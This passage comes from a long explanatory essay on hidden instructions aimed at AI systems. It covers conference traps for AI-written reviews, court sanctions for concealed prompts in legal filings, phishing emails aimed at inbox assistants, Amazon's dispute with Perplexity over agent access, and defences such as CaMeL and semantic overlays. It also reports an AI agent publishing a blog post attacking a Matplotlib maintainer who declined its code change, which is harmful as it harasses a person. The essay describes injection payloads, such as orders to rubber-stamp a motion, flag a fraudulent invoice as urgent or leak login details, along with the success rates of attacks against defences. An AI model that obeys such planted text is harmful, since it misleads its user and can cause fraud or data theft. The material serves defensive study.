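One of the team's lists contained 109,989 made-up citations, each combining one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years. The team checked it against 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed. These reviews contained about 320 of the citations in total, an average of 0.032 per review. The chance of falsely accusing anybody would therefore have been at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3 per cent.

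A shorter list gives much weaker evidence. The team also tried natural-sounding opening phrases, but these had only 1,200 combinations. About 1.2 per cent of the old reviews, roughly 120, began with one of them, so the bound rose to 10 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the team had to discard so many reviews and phrases that the test caught only 6 per cent of the AI-written reviews it should have found.

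The simplest way of hiding the instruction put the made-up citation in 98.6 per cent of AI-written reviews. When another model paraphrased the reviews, at least 94 per cent kept it. The models in these tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Rao and colleagues also warned that authors could use the same technique to obtain better reviews.

### How ICML used it in 2026

ICML put the method into practice the following year. It did so in five steps.

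1. *Reviewers chose a policy.* In December 2025 the organisers announced two policies, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, based partly on surveys of past reviewers. Policy A banned AI. Policy B allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Authors could insist on Policy A. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.
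2. *The organisers gave notice.* They announced that they would use automated tools to look for AI use. ICML also warned that breaking the assigned policy could lead it to reject the reviewer's own submissions.
3. *They marked the papers.* For each paper they drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction telling any model to include both in its review.
4. *They searched the reviews.* Software looked for the two phrases, and a person checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was simply reporting it.
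5. *They acted only on Policy A reviews.* Under Policy B, a match did not prove that the reviewer had broken a rule.

Requiring two phrases makes coincidence very unlikely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. Suppose an ordinary review contains eight of the phrases, which make 28 pairs. The chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs for that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion. Over roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the figure the organisers calculated from the real reviews.

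Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were *reciprocal reviewers*, authors who have to review other people's papers to submit their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. Many of those papers presumably had co-authors who had broken no rule.

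The organisers accept that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, those who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. It misses anyone who notices the instruction or rewrites the answer, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Models also do not always follow the instruction, though in tests before the submission deadline most followed it more than 80 per cent of the time.

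*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged about 1.5 per cent of Policy A reviews. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of Policy A reviewers admitted using AI, even though the survey excluded everyone the organisers had caught. The difference between counting reviews and counting reviewers could explain at most a fivefold gap, because reviewers wrote only about five reviews each on average. Much of the rest may be lighter use, such as polishing, which Policy A also forbade but which need not involve giving a model the marked file.

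Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment, which complicates the case for enforcement. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of those assigned to Policy A and 26.5 per cent of those that stayed under Policy B, and their scores were almost identical. Both policies forbade AI-written reviews and many reviewers broke both, so the result does not show that such reviews are harmless. It suggests that ICML's promise to authors is the better argument for enforcing Policy A. For 29.4 per cent of main-track papers, the authors had openly insisted on a review without AI, which is what the defenders of the trap said they wanted, and the reviewers had agreed to it.

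### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted hidden instructions for its 2026 reviews. Nihar Shah, who co-developed the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, had shared it with the NeurIPS organisers. The conference bars reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but they may use AI for background research.

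Shortly before ICML met in July 2026, The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. He also thinks banning AI is the wrong policy. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. She called it a poor mechanism that blames reviewers for larger problems in the system.

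Shah replied that the approach is feasible and had caught hundreds of people at ICML. He reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI reviews without making any effort. Neither his impression nor the complaints on social media are a reliable guide to general opinion.

Auer's complaint about trust is weaker at ICML, where reviewers could choose a policy that allowed some AI use and were notified that the organisers would check. At NeurIPS, the ban on uploading papers was part of the conference's general rules, so reviewers had less say in the arrangement, though they still had a duty to keep papers confidential.

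An honest author could also lose a place because of hidden text that the organisers wrote. Auer noticed such text in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. He fears that other reviewers have made the same mistake without correcting it. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who never contact the committee will not be told. The committee declined to discuss the instructions in detail, saying this would make them less effective.

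Conferences also manage AI in peer review without hidden traps. ICLR told participants in its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model. In an experiment, NeurIPS gave some reviewers access to a model through OpenReview, the website where they submit their reviews.

### Obey, ignore or disclose

The organisers and the authors used the same technique, but the authors wanted a better verdict for themselves, while the organisers wanted to enforce a rule that reviewers had accepted. The organisers' marker did not favour any paper. They would also pass the publicity test more easily, since ICML had announced beforehand that it would look for AI use. These differences justify treating the two groups differently, but a reviewer's model can't detect most of them. It finds hidden text of unknown origin in a PDF, and an author could easily write something that appears to come from the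 organisers.

A reviewer who accepts Policy A agrees to let the organisers check for AI use. Someone might argue that this also gives the organisers' marker delegated authority, but agreeing to a check is different from letting the organisers instruct the reviewer's software. Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, the organisers' text is therefore information, just like the author's.

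The model has three main options:

| Response | Author's request for praise | Organisers' marker |
|---|---|---|
| Obey without comment | The review misleads the editor | The organisers catch the reviewer, but the model has secretly altered the reviewer's work |
| Ignore without comment | The review is sound, but nobody learns of the misconduct | The review contains no marker, and the breach goes unnoticed |
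| Disclose and do not follow | The reviewer can report the author | The reviewer learns of the trap, and may stop using AI or hide having done so |

Telling the reviewer is clearly the best response when a paper contains a hidden request for praise. ICML requires reviewers to tell the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, about anything that might be a reason to reject one, and they can't report hidden text if the model doesn't mention it. This works less well where AI is banned, because reporting the text may reveal that the reviewer used AI.

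The marker is a harder case because inserting it would help enforce a legitimate rule. But a model that secretly marks its user's work for a conference would also do so for anyone else who can add text to a file. If the marker is a made-up citation, the model would also be inserting a falsehood. Disclosure is the better general policy here too, even though it protects some reviewers who are breaking their word.

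The organisers would lose most of their detections if models warned reviewers about the marker or stopped following the hidden instruction. Suppose ICML's reviewers behaved as they did in 2026, except that their models warned them about the marker and nine in ten then removed it. The number of flagged reviews would fall from 795 to about 80. If models instead gave no warning but followed the instruction 5 per cent of the time rather than 80 per cent, the organisers would flag about 50.

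Older models rarely gave such warnings. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether papers contained hidden instructions of this kind, it identified between 3 and 19 per cent of them, depending on the marker. It sometimes reported the instruction but still followed it when asked for a review. Newer models can notice much more, as Claude Opus 4 did in tests by Tomazini and colleagues after the user warned it.

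Markers may still work for longer than requests for praise. A request to include a harmless phrase resembles an instruction about wording, the kind that models resisted least in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. Training models to better resist manipulative authors will probably weaken the organisers' traps eventually, because the traps also rely on a model following text that its user did not write.

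The model's warning should say that the file contains hidden text addressed to AI systems, that the authors or the organisers may have added it, and that the conference may restrict the use of AI. This would help to prevent Auer's mistake and give a reviewer who had forgotten the policy a chance to stop. If the reviewer has told the model that AI is banned, the model can reasonably decline to write the review. It should not contact the organisers itself, since both developers' rules discourage this.

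Organisers can gain authority over a reviewer's model by supplying it. In the NeurIPS experiment, the conference provides the interface, so it is a principal and can openly limit how the model helps. Reviewers could still paste the paper into another chatbot, but those who wanted help would have less reason to.

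## Cases from courts, email, websites and code repositories

A conference that finds a hidden instruction can reject the paper. Courts have more power over the people who submit documents to them, and in 2026 judges in Brazil and the United States began to punish people for hiding instructions in legal filings.

### The petition in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a petition. They had used white text on a white background to tell any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever else anyone asked it to do. Their client was seeking recognition of an employment relationship, severance pay, overtime and a hazard allowance, in a claim worth R$842,500.87.

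Sagin describes the ruling in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an account for the Mato Grosso bar association. The judge fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the claim's value, about R$84,250, which was half the legal maximum. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. The instruction had affected nothing, because the defendant never responded to the claim. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI system read it.

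Defendants contest petitions, so the lawyers were probably targeting software that the defendant might use. *AI Prompt Injections*, a note for employers by the law firm Mintz, describes the target as the court's own tools, and Sagin thinks the text could have affected either. If the target was the defendant's software, the case closely resembles the gym manager's contract, since a model working for one side would have read a document in which the other side's lawyers asked it to do its job badly.

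Brazilian law normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar. The judge made an exception because drafting a petition is the lawyer's exclusive responsibility and sabotaging the justice system is not part of representing a client. He did not fine the client, and he granted part of the claim. His approach is a good model for handling other documents with hidden instructions. A hidden instruction is evidence about whoever inserted it, but it doesn't make the rest of the document false, and the person who stands to lose may not have known about it.

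Accounts differ on who found the text. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, a generative AI tool that Brazilian labour courts use to help draft rulings. Sagin writes that the judge noticed irregularities in the document and revealed the words by changing the font colour. Both accounts could be true if the tool flagged the text and the judge confirmed it. Either way, one detection is little evidence of how reliably court software finds such text. Sagin argues that compulsory human review is the main protection for Brazilian courts, and that there is little public evidence of filters that remove invisible text.

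Other Brazilian institutions soon acted. In June, Rondônia's state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for allegedly using the same technique. The bar's president ordered the suspension before formally receiving the court's report, subject to confirmation by the bar's council, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a guidance note for judges in Minas Gerais, classifies hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation. Acre's state courts adopted that note in July through CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026).

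### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. According to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*, he filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026, asking to win because the other side had not done what the rules required. The motion contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI model to agree with it and reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

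Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text. Elliott then concealed more, including a greeting and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip, some of it on the morning of the hearing.

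On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. The lawsuit continues, but Elliott must now file on paper. The law firm Alston & Bird believes this is the first time an American court has sanctioned a litigant for trying to manipulate a court's AI tools.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no such tool to reach. It does use AI for other work. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's explanation that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling and a Westlaw tool to check his legal authorities. A court can therefore put other people's documents through a model without ever asking one to decide anything, and a hidden instruction could distort a translation as well as a summary.

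Connecticut's existing rule on AI requires people to verify what AI tools produce for them. Spader found that it did not cover someone who tampers with the input to another person's tool, so he relied on the duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings.

Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts restrict these communications because the other side cannot answer an argument it has not seen. He also compared the hidden text to sending an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror. He answered the objection that the attempt had no effect by saying that a concealed lie is improper even if its target never reads it.

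The comparison with a private communication is slightly inexact, because the defendant received the same file and could have extracted the words. But few people would think to do that, and Elliott was counting on it. The comparison also fits Parauapebas less well if the lawyers there were aiming at the defendant's software. That would be more like slipping the other side's paralegal a note asking for poor work, which is wrong even if no judge is involved, because it interferes with someone else's assistant.

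Spader also applied something close to the publicity test. He noted that Elliott could have written about the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose.

### The claim to be auditing the court

Elliott described the hidden text as an audit. Some of the court's earlier orders had contained only the word "DENIED", which Elliott took as a reason to check whether anyone was reading the filings. People have an interest in knowing whether software is deciding their case, and Elliott could have openly asked the court to have a person read the motion or to disclose any use of AI.

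In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the instruction, or an AI system would encounter it, which would confirm that the court was using one.

The first outcome did not occur, since a person found the text in a court that did not use AI for this purpose. The second would not have provided the confirmation Elliott wanted, because a favourable ruling could come from either a manipulated model or a persuaded judge. A hidden request for praise fails to expose a careless reviewer for the same reason. A neutral marker like ICML's might have worked, but Elliott asked for a favourable ruling instead.

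404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott, and when the reporters asked about prompt injection, it said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is only one test, and a model's later description of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what happened. Ignoring the instruction silently is also a practical problem, because a clerk who didn't ask might not have learned that the filing contained one.

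Elliott's one good objection to the penalty was that a paper filing can contain pale grey text that survives scanning. Spader's order makes concealment harder, but it would not stop a determined litigant, and it depends on staff continuing to look at the page.

### Hidden instructions in email

Most reports about email come from companies that sell protection against malicious messages. They see a lot of mail, but they have a commercial interest in reporting new threats, and they rarely say what happened to the recipients.

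On 7 October 2026 one such company, Barracuda, described a campaign that addressed the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant in the same message. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the visible part looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password supplied. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen login details. If the recipient overlooked the message, hidden text could make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. The email also passed filters that rely on a sender's reputation, because it came from a public-sector domain.

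A person who would distrust an urgent email from a stranger may trust the same claim when their own assistant repeats it in a summary, because it no longer looks like the sender's words.

Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to add a false priority action to its summary, telling an employee to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant would not need permission to move money, since the employee would do that. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* page lists a 26 October attack report on an invoice-fraud campaign that included instructions for AI agents that handle email.

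Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Some senders target the security scanner that decides whether to deliver the message, rather than the recipient's assistant. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from 6 September 2025 with hidden text telling a language model to classify it as harmless. As in OpenAI's spam comment example, the sender was trying to dictate a judgement that someone else had asked for.

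Some hidden text contains no instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* reports that phishers add invisible passages about sportswear or a love story, hoping that so much innocent text will make the whole message look harmless. A researcher named Wescott saw a few dozen such cases in one week but had not seen the tactic work.

Ordinary warning signs remain useful for catching emails with hidden text. Sublime Security says in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* that it caught one such email because the message imitated a brand, used urgent language, contained suspicious links and came from a first-time sender. A scanner can weigh these signs without detecting or interpreting the hidden text.

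### Which sender requests an assistant can act on unasked

Most emails that ask for something are honest, and much of managing an inbox is finding out what people want. The table applies the developers' general rules and the earlier classification of requests to an assistant whose owner has asked for help with email but has not mentioned the particular message.

| Sender's request | What the assistant can do unasked | What needs the owner's decision |
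|---|---|---|
| Reply by Thursday | List the deadline and draft a reply | Sending the reply |
| Copy in a colleague | Add the colleague to the draft | Including anyone who should not see the thread |
| Keep this message confidential | Leave it out of summaries for other people, and tell the owner | Forwarding or quoting it |
| Move a meeting | Check the calendar and suggest times | Accepting, if the change affects other people |
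| Pay an invoice into a new account | Point out that the account has changed | Changing the details or paying |
| Show this message as urgent | Look for a real deadline | Nothing, since the owner's own priorities settle the ranking |

The actions in the middle column are easy to reverse, and the owner can see them before they affect anyone outside. The owner can also add actions to that column. For example, an owner who has told the assistant to accept any meeting request from their own team has delegated that decision, and asking again would be a nuisance.

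Requests for confidentiality are the most open to abuse. A sender may reasonably ask that a message go no further than its recipient, and the assistant can warn the owner before forwarding it. But the assistant should not hide the message from the owner. A fraudster posing as a director might ask an accounts clerk to keep a payment quiet until a deal is complete so that nobody checks it. If a request for secrecy accompanies a request for money, the assistant has more reason to alert the owner.

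For payments, the owner should confirm new bank details through a telephone number or contact they already had, because a reply to the email may go to a fraudster. Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. This protects the owner only if the approver sees the original request, since someone who approves the assistant's summary could be approving the attacker's words.

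### Websites that ask agents to stay out

Since the 1990s, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask *crawlers* (programs that fetch pages automatically) to leave parts of their sites alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a formal version in 2022 and stated in it that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A robots.txt file is therefore a request, and it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to honour it.

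In 2025 the same organisation set up a working group on AI preferences to develop a standard way for publishers to say how AI systems may use their content. A publisher might, for example, welcome search engines but object to companies training models on its articles. With a standard in place, companies that run crawlers could no longer use the excuse that they couldn't tell what a publisher wanted, though the standard would not force them to comply.

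Neither crawler rules nor preferences about training fit a shopping agent very well. Crawler rules were developed for software that collects pages for its operator, while a shopping agent visits a particular page because a person sent it there. Google's documentation has accordingly said that fetchers acting on a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. A preference about training doesn't settle the matter either, because a shop may not mind how its text is used and still want human customers.

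The main legal test so far is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said Perplexity had agreed to stop using AI agents in Amazon's store unless the two companies reached terms, but had since gone back on that agreement. Amazon then sued. According to Payments Dive, Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" or to have an assistant act for you.

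On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, because it had continued after Amazon told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

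On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" a website. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, because the assistant is a tool.

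The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. But they limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the judges say that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

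Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to argue that the August decision rested on an incomplete record. That weekend it had also started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

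Amazon's notice is a stronger request than a line in robots.txt because the user may have accepted a contract that forbids sending an agent. Amazon has no authority over the agent itself, but in the earlier classification it would then be exercising a right that also binds the requester. An agent that encounters the notice should stop, tell the user what it says and mention that continuing might breach the terms of their account. The user can finish the purchase by hand. The agent should not disguise itself as a person to get past the block, because that would deceive Amazon as well as disregard its wishes.

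A model has less reason to comply when the owner of a public blog posts a notice asking AI systems not to summarise its articles. A reader who hasn't agreed to any terms could describe an article to a friend, so a model can generally summarise it for that reader and mention the notice if the reader plans to publish the summary. The model has more reason to follow the notice if it is asked to collect every article on the site, since the owner's costs and lost readers grow with the number of pages taken.

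Commenting on McCarthy's post, Goldman sees problems on both sides. If contracts could exclude any tool an owner disliked, people would risk legal trouble in ordinary browsing without knowing it. Yet Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic, though they will claim more than they need. Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is its advertising and upselling, while Amazon says agents give customers worse results by bypassing its personalised pages. Neither motive settles whether a customer may use an agent. A blind customer who depends on an agent to use the site has a much better reason to object to a ban than someone who uses one for convenience.

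### Maintainers who address AI contributors

In code repositories, maintainers often address AI systems and their users openly. An AGENTS.md file mostly helps a developer's agent work on the code, while a contribution guide sets conditions for changes that outsiders want the project to accept.

Some code projects restrict AI-assisted contributions or require contributors to disclose them. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, forbade contributions created with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring contributors to disclose AI assistance in August 2025. Under the Linux kernel's guidance for coding assistants, contributions should carry a tag naming the tool, and a human should add the sign-off that certifies the contributor's right to submit the code.

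Maintainers cannot give orders to a stranger's agent, but they decide what enters their project. A developer who wants them to accept a change therefore has good reason to follow their guide, and an agent can normally add the AI disclosure without asking. If the project bans AI contributions, the agent should say so before it starts. The developer may still want the change for a private copy, which open-source licences generally allow and the ban does not cover. If the developer tells the agent to state falsely that no AI was involved, the agent should decline, since maintainers would rely on the statement.

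An agent may also react badly when maintainers enforce a rule. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, closed a code change from an AI agent because the project wanted a human involved in contributions. By his account, the agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh had only declined the change, but he was now affected by the agent's actions, whatever its operator had told it to do. The rule kept the change out of the project, but enforcing it took his time and exposed him to harassment.

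Developers and maintainers have reasonable objections to these notices. A ban is hard to enforce when AI-assisted code looks like any other code, so it may burden honest contributors most. "AI assistance" can also mean anything from correcting a spelling to writing an entire program. Disclosure is easier to justify than a ban if maintainers mainly want to know how closely to review a change, but a ban makes more sense if they object to the copyright risk itself.

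A project cannot tell from the number of disclosures what share of AI users comply. Suppose 20 out of 100 contributors disclose that they used AI. If 25 of the 100 actually used it, the disclosure rate is 80 per cent, but if 80 did, the rate is only 25 per cent.

Text aimed at coding assistants can also be hostile. Barracuda describes altered web documentation that could lead an assistant to add a line to a program's authentication code that leaks login details. As in the README experiments by Kao and colleagues, the danger comes from material that a developer would normally want the assistant to follow.

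### Attempts that nobody noticed

All these cases became known because somebody found the text or objected to the agent. Three publicly reported cases, including the allegation in Rondônia, come from courts in Brazil and Connecticut. The actual number there would be three if readers notice every hidden instruction, or about 150 if they notice one in 50. We can't tell from these cases what share readers notice, and the cases probably overrepresent clumsy authors, such as one who leaves conspicuous white space.

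A better estimate requires searching documents that nobody suspected. Mintz cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés that found hidden injections in about 1 per cent, mostly padding rather than instructions. Readers should not apply that rate to court filings, because lawyers sign their work and risk their licences, while a job applicant may risk only a rejection.

Brazil's courts could attempt a similar count. Sagin reports that their national repository held about 3.6 billion documents in plain text in 2023, and he expects audits to find hidden commands easily. But plain text does not record font color, so an audit would also need the original files to tell whether a petition hid an instruction in white text or openly discussed one.

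Successful attempts are even harder to count. If an employee pays an invoice into a fraudster's account, the real supplier will eventually ask for its money, and somebody may trace the cause. But if the defendant in Parauapebas had used an AI tool and filed a weak response, the court would have seen only that the response was weak. Finding out whether the hidden text was the cause would require checking the tool's records and running it again on a clean copy of the petition.

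## Ways to specify and enforce who may instruct the model

Readers probably miss many hidden instructions, so relying on someone to notice them is risky. Engineers can instead label each passage with its source, or restrict what an agent can do after reading it. Labels work only if the model respects them, but restrictions in the surrounding software can hold even when a document misleads the model. Neither method gives a requester an easy way to grant a document limited authority. The gym manager needs one because the vendor's draft contains both a sensible request about layout and an improper one about section 9.

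### Marking the source of text

Developers can most easily distinguish a document from the requester's instructions by using ordinary text. They can put the document between delimiters, repeat the requester's task after it (*sandwiching*), or alter the document's text throughout so that the model can recognise it (*spotlighting*). But a document's author can imitate ordinary delimiters unless the developer's software removes the imitations.

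A reserved format is harder to imitate. OpenAI defines a message's content as a sequence of chunks and gives untrusted text its own chunk type. Developers have not always known how to use this type. In the forum thread *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, one developer asked whether typing the label around a passage was the correct format. Another replied that the developer's model was older than the feature, and that GPT-4.1 seemed less likely to obey instructions inside such blocks. The reply was based on an informal test, and a document's author could type the same label.

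In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) compared several marks on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. One test put a harmless question in a document and separately had the requester ask the same question. The model should answer the question when the requester asks it and ignore it when it appears in the document. The second column covers only questions that the model answered for the requester.

| Mark | Questions ignored in documents | Questions answered for the requester | Attacks that worked in another test |
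|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Sandwiching | 40.0% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Spotlighting | 47.9% | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Text delimiters, with retraining | 97.4% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Reserved tokens, with retraining | 98.1% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.5% |

Retraining made the model respect the marks, but also made it worse at following the requester. In one example, the requester asked for a modern version of the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and for the name of the river that runs through London. A model retrained with reserved tokens modernised the sentence but ignored the question about the river.

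A *semantic overlay* is a mark that is not part of the text. At the tokens that the developer's software has marked, a small trained network f reads each token's vector h before every layer except the first and adds a correction:

h′ = h + f(h)

The original model does not change, and only marked tokens receive corrections. These corrections soon distinguish "delete" in the vendor's note from "delete" in the manager's message. Whoever writes the contract can supply only words, so they cannot create or remove a mark.

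Marking every tool output reduced the success rate of attacks on agents in the AgentDojo benchmark from 12.8 per cent to zero. The agents completed 89.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.7 per cent without the overlay. The model could still read the marked text, and quoted all 500 test passages exactly. In very long prompts, however, marking the passage that contained the answer lowered accuracy by about 8 points. A much simpler correction did almost as well as Penman's network on most tests, so most of the benefit seems to come from training a correction on the marked text, whatever form the correction takes.

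An author cannot forge the mark but can look for wording that stops the model from responding to it as intended. When another model rewrote the attacks, 10.8 per cent succeeded. An attacker with access to the model's weights succeeded on 72 per cent of items, and further training against such attacks reduced this to 14 per cent. Another automated attacker relied mostly on false premises, which an overlay against following instructions is not designed to stop.

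Penman trained the overlay to give the answer the model would have given without the planted instruction. This teaches a model to ignore an instruction, but probably not to report it. The gym manager might get a sound review of section 9 and never learn about the vendor's note.

The overlay also failed when a developer told the model to follow a document. Penman had another model make 222 attempts to defeat an earlier version. The attempts that relied only on a passage's claim to authority all failed. The successful ones all involved a developer's order to treat the document as instructions, such as "follow the steps in the document". The model then followed the marked steps as if the developer had written them. When the developer also forbade an output that the steps would produce, six nearly identical trials split four to two. Penman suggests training models on a hierarchy of instructions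 that includes "bounded forms of delegation".

### Fixing the plan before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to achieve this is to choose the actions before the agent reads the text.

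CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. A planning model receives the requester's instruction and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. A reading model processes documents but has no tools. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and stores the documents' contents without passing them to the planning model.

Suppose the gym manager asks an agent to summarise the vendor's draft and email the summary to Dana, who handles the gym's finances. The planning model might write a program with three steps:

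1. Open the draft.
2. Ask the reading model for a summary.
3. Email the summary to Dana.

Even if the draft contains an instruction to email the gym's customer list to the vendor, that instruction cannot add a fourth step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the requester's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

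The program can contain branches, and a document can influence which one the agent takes. If the manager asks the agent to email a lawyer when the contract lasts more than a year and to email Dana otherwise, the vendor's text may affect who receives the email. Both emails were in the plan, so this *branch steering* does not break the guarantee.

A document can also influence the details of a planned action, so CaMeL can check each tool call against a policy that accounts for where the data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injected instruction that changes a recipient's address, which such a policy can stop.

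The guarantee holds only if the requester's message is trustworthy. If the manager pastes the contract into the message box, the planning model reads the vendor's note along with the request. The interpreter must also track data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it can miss some indirect dependencies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, the language the plans are written in, prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

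Teams of agents create another gap, because a document's author can gain a requester's authority when one agent passes the text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a job applicant database to email the data to an outsider, then asked a team of three agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinating agent put the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its requester's words and planned the extra email.

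Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5 per cent. For the newest models, CaMeL therefore mainly protects against attacks that no test yet includes.

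Models complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. Published results compiled by Penman show that it reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate on AgentDojo from 90.7 to 63.9 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 86.6 to 74.2 per cent. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate of those two by less than one further point.

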